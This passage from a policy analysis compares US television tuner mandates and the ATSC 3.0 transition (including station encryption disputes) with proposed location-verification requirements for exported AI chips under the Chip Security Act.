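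In this example, the date works by threatening to take channels away, whereas a UHF tuner in the 1950s brought in new stations. Czarnecki's conclusion is similarly limited, since it holds only if broadcasting continues to serve important public functions and ATSC 3.0 can credibly preserve or expand them. A model can show that people are stuck in one outcome, but whether the other outcome is better depends on the values assigned to it. In its *ATSC Comments* (2026), the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out that the case for a rapid transition weakens if viewers are satisfied with what they have.

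An early date would also leave many sets without an ATSC 3.0 tuner. If the FCC had required tuners in all new sets from February 2027, about 82 percent of sets would still lack one in February 2028 and about 62 percent in February 2030, the two dates in NAB's petition. This assumes that the share without a tuner would fall from 94 percent by 13 percent a year, the rate at which UHF sets spread in the late 1960s. That rate applied to households rather than individual sets, so these estimates are rough. Most of the sets without a tuner would not be connected to an antenna, but the others would need millions of converters.

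Letting each station choose when to stop broadcasting in ATSC 1.0, as the FCC proposed, might do little to break the deadlock. A station that stopped before its competitors would lose viewers to them, and advertising provides more than half of broadcasters' revenue. Under current rules, the station would also lose its right to demand that cable systems carry it. In NAB's report, broadcasters said they were unlikely to stop simulcasting until most consumers could receive ATSC 3.0. Public Knowledge worried that some stations might stop sooner, leaving viewers with a different cutoff on each channel. A group representing cable and satellite companies warned that a station might switch early if selling data paid better than reaching viewers. The CTA thought an immediate end to simulcasting would amount to a tuner mandate, since viewers would have to buy an ATSC 3.0 tuner to keep their channels.

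The two industries also disagree about timing. NAB says manufacturers redesign their sets every year and could comply within 12 months of an order. The CTA wants at least 36 months to plan, license, test and produce hundreds of models. NAB says manufacturers often cited a cycle of 18 to 24 months during the switch to digital.

### Encrypted channels

A television with an ATSC 3.0 tuner may still be unable to show a channel, because the standard allows stations to encrypt their broadcasts. The set needs a digital key to decrypt them, and to get access to the keys, its maker needs a license from the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), a private body founded by ABC, CBS, Fox, NBCUniversal, Univision and Pearl TV. The system also relies on Widevine, Google's content-protection software.

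The best-known dispute involves SiliconDust, whose HDHomeRun was the first ATSC 3.0 receiver box on the market in 2020. The box receives broadcasts and sends them over a home network to other screens. Many owners could no longer watch stations that began encrypting their signals. Pearl TV told the FCC that the box used a chip from a subsidiary of Huawei, a Chinese company that the agency considers a security threat, and that it lacked a Widevine license. SiliconDust replied that it did not need the license, and that the requirements appeared seven months after its player devices passed certification. Thousands of people have written to the FCC to oppose encryption.

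Buyers cannot rely on the NextGen TV logo either, because the logo program is separate from A3SA's. Most manufacturers put their devices through both, and the organizers have discussed combining them. NAB calls the early problems temporary and says newer sets handle encryption better. That may be true of televisions from large manufacturers, but small companies have more difficulty because they must pay for licensing and testing, and A3SA sets different conditions for different types of device.

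NAB says stations need encryption to compete for sports and other valuable programs, whose owners worry about piracy. It cites Aereo and Locast, two services that retransmitted broadcasts without permission until courts stopped them. Encrypting the ATSC 3.0 version can do little to stop such services while stations transmit the same programs unencrypted in ATSC 1.0, but it would do more once simulcasting ended.

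The dispute bears on a tuner mandate because the FCC has asked whether a set that cannot display encrypted signals would be "adequately receiving" them. That phrase comes from the 1962 Act and was at issue in the 1980 case about tuner noise. If the set would not be, manufacturers would need A3SA's approval to obey the law. Public Knowledge (2025) and other consumer groups warned that the FCC would then "outsource the operability of broadcast reception to a private entity".

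NAB replies that A3SA administers a technical system and has no contracts with viewers, but A3SA's power comes from its contracts with manufacturers and stations. A television company can now refuse A3SA's terms and sell sets without ATSC 3.0. If a mandate covered encrypted signals, the company could refuse only if it stopped selling sets that receive broadcasts.

NAB's position is also hard to reconcile with its own arguments. It wants the FCC to require ATSC 3.0 tuners and to make clear that viewers should be able to find broadcasts easily on the screen, citing the surviving 1970s rule that UHF channels be as easy to tune as VHF ones. Yet it opposes requiring sets to display encrypted broadcasts, saying the market will solve that problem. In the same comments, it calls decryption "a standard, integrated part of the ATSC 3.0 reception process". If that is right, decryption looks like part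 of "adequately receiving" a signal, and the FCC would have a good argument that the Act covers it.

NAB had a reason to describe decryption that way, because the Communications Act defines broadcasting as transmission intended for reception by the public. The FCC has treated encryption that makes a program unusable without a decoder as a sign that a service is not broadcasting. The consumer groups argue that encrypted ATSC 3.0 does not meet that definition. NAB answers that the programs are free, viewers sign no contract, and ordinary sets with the right receiver can decode them. That description seems fair for a new licensed television but less so for a SiliconDust box.

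A3SA has approved rules that protect viewers' ability to record programs, keep unlimited copies and skip advertisements. These rules apply only while a station simulcasts in ATSC 1.0, so the protection would end when viewers lost the unencrypted alternative. NAB would accept a limited FCC rule on the subject, but the agency might not be able to adopt one, because in 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down similar rules for satellite companies.

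A3SA also has influence over stations that do not encrypt. ATSC's standard requires every station to add a digital signature that lets a set confirm where the broadcast came from. A3SA plans a date, which it calls "high noon," after which sets that follow its rules would block unsigned broadcasts or show an error message. Weigel told the FCC that when it simulated this with a test laboratory, unsigned channels did not appear even when they were unencrypted. A signing certificate costs $998 a year, which is a small expense for most stations, though a group representing low-power stations says some could not afford it. Weigel is more concerned that A3SA, whose founders include competitors of the stations it certifies, could revoke a certificate and remove a government-licensed station from most new televisions.

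The argument spread to emergency alerts in 2026. Weigel claimed that the system threatened them, while A3SA blamed the way two devices had implemented encryption (Winslow 2026, *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS*). In October, SiliconDust asked stations to turn off encryption during a nationwide alert test (Kurz 2026, *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*). Supporters claim better alerts as one of the main public benefits of ATSC 3.0, so even a problem limited to a few devices weakens the case for requiring it.

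### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, the FCC had still not required ATSC 3.0 tuners or set an end date for ATSC 1.0. On December 2, its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency was not "all in" on any one plan for the broadcast frequencies. He listed four options: ATSC 3.0, a rival technology called 5G broadcast, an auction of the frequencies, and doing nothing (Tayloe and Daneman, *Carr*, 2026). He called ATSC 3.0 "amazing" and said the FCC might do more to promote it, but that it raised complicated questions. He expected the agency to take up the future of the frequencies in 2027.

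Rob Folliard of Gray said at the same event that broadcasters' priority for 2027 was to get final ATSC 3.0 rules and "a hard sunset date". He said it was hard to get manufacturers to commit to the new equipment without a date.

5G Broadcast, a rival technology that transmits television using methods developed for mobile phones, gives manufacturers another reason to wait. Butts (2026) reports in *LPTV Advocates Petition FCC for Voluntary 5G Broadcasts* that in August 2026 advocates for low-power stations asked the FCC to let those stations adopt it voluntarily and opposed any requirement that they use ATSC 3.0. Carr said the FCC still had to work out whether the two technologies were incompatible. If the FCC mandates ATSC 3.0 tuners before it has done so, buyers could have to pay for a standard that some stations later abandon.

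The FCC must decide whether to extend its requirement that stations follow A/322, the technical standard that specifies the forms an ATSC 3.0 signal may take. The requirement expires on July 17, 2027, and the CTA wants it extended. If it lapses, a station could lawfully broadcast in a form that the ATSC 3.0 sets already in people's homes cannot receive.

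## Proposals to require governance features in AI chips

A hardware governance feature is a function built into an AI chip that lets someone other than the chip's user verify or limit where the chip runs or what it does. A law requiring one would resemble a tuner mandate because manufacturers would have to add something most of their customers had not asked for.

Smuggling is the main reason for the current demand for such a law. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, but some get there anyway. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Senators also asked him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, *Transcript of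 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Some researchers want chips to do far more than reveal their location. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a programmable device that would enforce rules agreed among governments and block forbidden computations. Such devices are attractive because inspectors can't tell what chips are computing by walking through a data center. They may take several years to develop and deploy. Location verification is much simpler, and Congress may soon require it for some chips.

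### What a location check measures

Advanced AI chips already contain a secret cryptographic key that lets each one prove its identity. In a location check, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message. The chip signs a reply with its key, and the server records how long the reply took. The check does not expose the data the chip is processing. GPS would not work because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

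The delay sets a limit on the distance, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *ct* / 2

Each millisecond of reply time allows for a distance of about 150 kilometers. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away and cannot be in China, since even the island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit is 6,000 kilometers, a range that includes both Singapore and Beijing. A slow reply therefore does not prove that the chip is in China, because it could be near the landmark on a slow network.

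Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

A successful check proves that a chip with the right key was switched on, connected and within a certain distance at that moment. It gives no information about the weeks a chip spends in transit or in a warehouse, when it cannot respond. The check also depends on the key staying secret. If someone extracts the key, another chip can use it to pass as the original. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this the main security problem.

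A chip's location also does not identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. This limits what any location rule can achieve. The commentary also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but that looks doubtful now that Nvidia is selling a tool that does something close to it.

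Cost is a smaller obstacle than it was for tuners. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that favors the idea, estimated that a scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That was too low, as a later report from the same institute, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald 2026), put the software at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the servers covered a million chips, even the top figure would come to only $12.50 per chip a year. The estimates leave out the cost of following up suspicious results, which may well be the larger expense.

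### Who would run it

In June 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, urged chip designers to add software that would let an owner prove that a chip was not in China. Engineers have since demonstrated a rough version of the delay method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and initially made it optional. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement.

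Under this arrangement, the company that sold the chips also runs the system that might show they have been diverted. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from a Georgetown University research center, recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers instead, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends that a single body keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Without that record, a server can establish that a chip is in Malaysia but not whether it is supposed to be there.

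### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 8, 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The bill covers high-performance chips in export-control classes 3A090 and 4A090 and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The House version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

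Later drafts gave exporters more ways to comply. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable mechanisms: periodic audits at the customer's site, certifications by an American company that controls the chips, location checks through a landmark server, or others that the Commerce Department might approve. An August text, also from the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the government's deadline to one year.

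The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The central clause of that version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The requirement would apply to any covered chip "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country", so a chip sold and used inside the United States would need no mechanism. A program of audits could satisfy the law without any mechanism inside the chip. The bill is therefore narrower than the tuner rules, which covered every set imported or shipped between states and required a tuner inside each one.

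A rule that applied only to exports would miss chips bought in the United States and smuggled out, because they never go through the procedure that adds the mechanism. Smugglers would choose untracked chips, much as shoppers chose sets without digital tuners during the phases when the FCC required tuners in only 50 percent of the sets covered. Manufacturers might close the gap themselves by installing the same software on all their chips, since maintaining two versions is inconvenient.

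The committee text also limits the Commerce Department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Read literally, this would freeze chip security at that date's level, the same danger Judge Wald saw in Minow's promise about tuners. Meanwhile, people trying to get around the rules will keep improving their methods.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expected the bill to require ten more employees at BIS and cost $12 million through 2031. Although this cost is modest, BIS was already short of money. Avellar and Grunewald doubted that even the $450 million the administration had requested for fiscal 2027 would fill the gap.

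In June 2026, Huizenga (2026), the House sponsor, drafted an amendment to the annual defense bill that came closer to covering the whole industry. It would direct the Commerce Department to study possible mechanisms and develop incentives for their "industry-wide incorporation". Because it relies on incentives rather than a mandate, it is closer to the tax relief that Plotkin proposed for all-channel sets in 1955 than to the 1962 Act.

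By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had approved its version of that bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that the final package could appear within days.

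Of the three bills in the group, only the Chip Security Act concerns what happens to a chip after export. The AI Overwatch Act would bar, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line. It would also address Chinese companies' use of such chips over the internet. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. A ban on Blackwell sales would make smuggling more profitable, which strengthens the case for a way to detect it.

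### Objections, and how supporters answer them

Nvidia's slogan against built-in controls was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a feature that gives one outsider access may give it to others. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply from supporters of the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which does not forbid one. (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause does answer the charge that Congress is ordering Nvidia to build a kill switch. It also prevents the government from using this law to require more ambitious devices that block forbidden computations.

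The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, made a different objection in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later recalled that Nvidia's own technical staff had reacted by saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The company put nothing in writing, and Foster is hardly neutral, but Nvidia's announcement in November supports his claim that the basic method is feasible.

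Television makers who gave such warnings were wrong about the price of digital tuners but won in court over quieter UHF tuners. "Infeasible" can also mean either that a method does not exist or that it does not work well enough. CSET's assessment partly supports the second complaint. It concludes that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. It also finds that the checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald give the same method their highest rating for effectiveness, but they judge it as one layer among several, and they too say that determined people can evade it.

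The bill has support from both parties and from groups that seldom agree on technology. Dorsey (2026) argued in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, that nobody knows where the most important chips go and that routine location checks would help track them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

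In September 2026, Nvidia and its main American competitor, AMD, were also lobbying the White House to remove or soften the wider package of export provisions in the defense bill, according to Mills (2026), *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

When the three bills were first added to the defense package in July, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). That complaint applies more to the bans on chips and machinery than to location checks. But the checks give China another reason to prefer domestic suppliers, because governments dislike depending on hardware that reports to a rival's regulators.

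### Who benefits

The tuner mandates are an appealing precedent for requiring governance features in AI chips. After the market had failed to put a feature into every device, a national rule did so within a few years. How well the precedent applies depends on how closely a chip governance feature resembles a tuner.

A UHF tuner gave its owner more to watch once stations opened, but a location check gives a chip's owner no similar benefit, however many other chips have it. If the check keeps computing power from a rival, the United States and its allies benefit. This is an externality rather than a coordination failure, so the proposal is more like the FCC's digital mandate, which was meant to free frequencies for others, than its UHF mandate.

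If the law lapsed after everyone had complied, most chip owners would probably stop using the location check, so the mandate would have to be permanent.

Some chip owners have a use for location verification. A cloud company with thousands of chips in several countries may want to know where they are, and one that can prove its chips have not moved may get its next export license sooner. Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 chips, which suggests that this demand is real. But these customers are the least likely to be smuggling, so voluntary adoption reaches honest buyers first and may never reach the others. Television tuners also went first to the people who wanted UHF most, but this did no harm to the policy.

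### Makers who move first

The comparison works better for manufacturers. If only one chipmaker adds tracking, it may lose customers to those that do not, much as RCA feared losing sales to makers of cheaper VHF-only sets. A rule that applies to all manufacturers removes that fear.

A mandate protects firms only from competitors that must also follow it. Suppose two American firms each sell 100 chips abroad, and 10 customers of each dislike being tracked. If only one firm adds tracking, it could lose 10 sales to the other. If the law binds both, those 20 customers must accept tracking, do without the chips or buy from a country with no such law. If half of them buy foreign chips, each American firm loses five sales to foreign competitors, and regulators can no longer track some of the buyers they most wanted to watch.

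American chipmakers gain little from a rule that binds only them if the competitor they worry about is Chinese. This may be why the chip industry did not welcome a mandate the way RCA did in 1962.

Nvidia's decision in November to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign neoclouds counts against the idea that no firm can move first. At least two explanations are possible. One is the shortage of chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes production as the main limit on the growth of computing power, with demand well ahead of supply. Nvidia can therefore replace a customer who refuses its conditions, which RCA could not do. The other is pressure from Congress. Nvidia acted three days before its chief executive appeared before the Senate, when the defense bill was almost finished, and a company may prefer rules it writes itself. VHF station owners came to support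 the all-channel bill under a similar threat in 1962. If the shortage is the reason, the policy could weaken when chips become plentiful, and a law would then matter more than it does now.

### Owners who do not want it to work

Television owners have no reason to disable the tuner. At worst it goes unused, as it did in most homes with cable. The FCC could therefore check a few sets of each model before sale and assume the rest would keep working.

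The owner of a smuggled chip wants the location check to fail. He has the chip, time and perhaps expert help, and can interfere with the check or keep the chip from responding. A chip-governance rule therefore needs a feature that can withstand tampering by the chip's owner for years, which no tuner standard required. The closest equivalent in television is encryption in ATSC 3.0, which must also withstand tampering by the person who bought the set. It brought licenses, certification and complaints from small manufacturers, and a chip mandate might well do the same.

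A chip's failure to respond can still be useful evidence. A study of 1,056 high-end Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. At that rate, they would replace about 45 a year in a fleet of 10,000. If 500 stopped responding, faults would explain fewer than a tenth, and the rest would warrant an inquiry. This would not prove wrongdoing, because there may be innocent reasons, such as maintenance or a network kept offline for security. Under the clause on kill switches, the unresponsive chips would keep working in the meantime.

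Regulators can also check without relying on the chip. In one method that Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If the owner has diverted a share *f* of its chips and BIS asks for *k* of them, the chance of requesting at least one missing chip is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

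If a fifth of the chips were missing, ten requests would include at least one missing chip 89 percent of the time. If a twentieth were missing, ten requests would do so 40 percent of the time and fifty requests 92 percent. Like the converter box in 2009, checking chips this way directs effort to where the problem is likely to be. It requires a register of owners and secure storage at each office, but no new chip features.

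Physical checks can also be fooled. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they showed inspectors dummy servers bearing copied serial numbers. An electronic check would have made this harder, because a dummy server cannot sign a reply. Each method can catch some evasion that the other misses, which is the best argument for letting the Commerce Department choose among several, as the bill does. CSET similarly suggests letting companies try different approaches before BIS settles on any.

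### Chips made and sold abroad

The FCC could regulate every television sold in the United States, including foreign ones, because imported sets had to pass through customs. It was impractical for viewers to import their own sets to avoid a $50 tuner.

The Chip Security Act works in the opposite direction, placing a duty on American goods as they leave the country that must be enforced where American officials have little power. American export law still applies to the chips abroad, so a foreign company that resells them illegally can face American penalties, but collecting those penalties or arresting anyone usually requires another government's help. The United States also has no authority over chips that Chinese firms design and make for themselves. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese technology company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC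 through front companies. If that is true, even production outside China is hard to police.

Buyers badly want American chips for now, and foreign data centers will accept a location check to get them as long as the chips are much better than the alternatives. A rule that makes the chips less attractive reduces America's advantage, though a feature that costs a few dollars a year reduces it much less than a ban on sales would.

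A chipmaker could avoid the requirement by designing a product that falls just short of classes 3A090 and 4A090, much as television makers could avoid the tuner rules by selling monitors without tuners. Monitors did little harm to the FCC's policy, but many slightly weaker chips working together could do much of the computing that the chip requirement is meant to oversee.

### How soon would most chips have the feature?

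Televisions with UHF tuners spread as people replaced old sets. AI chips with a new feature would spread mainly because the total grows so fast. Suppose that installed computing power multiplies by *g* each year and that no old chip goes out of service. After *n* years, chips sold before the mandate make up a share of

1 / *g*ⁿ

| Yearly growth in computing power | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
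|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% | 4% |

If computing power doubles every year and all the added computing power has the required feature, half of the total has it after one year and three-quarters after two. By comparison, the share of homes without a UHF set took about five years to halve. How fast computing power grows over the next few years depends on how many chips factories can make rather than how many people want. CNAS expects new manufacturing capacity to take years to build, so growth could fall short of demand.

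These percentages overstate a mandate's effect, because the old chips in this calculation are all still running, whereas old televisions were thrown away. If a million chips exist when the law takes effect and the total doubles yearly, there will be the equivalent of eight million after three years, including the original million without the feature. At the failure rate in the supercomputer study, faults would remove only about 1.3 percent of that million. Owners will retire others as newer chips become cheaper to run, though more slowly during a shortage. For someone assembling a large untracked cluster, the number of old chips matters more than their share of the world's total, even if the cluster falls further behind the newest ones each year.

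With yearly doubling, each year of delay before the rule takes effect doubles the stock of chips without the feature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimates that even a device fitted alongside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. Over those two to three years, the stock would grow fourfold to eightfold.

Location checks could avoid much of this delay because they may need only a software update. Many AI chips now in use already have the keys that a location check requires, whereas a 1955 television needed new hardware to receive UHF. Honest owners would install the update if the manufacturer or the government insisted. Smuggled chips are harder to update because someone has to find them first, through tips, intelligence or the owner's own report. In 2009 the government did not have to look for people with analog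 sets, because they requested converters to keep their channels. A smuggled chip keeps working without the update, and its owner has good reason not to request it.
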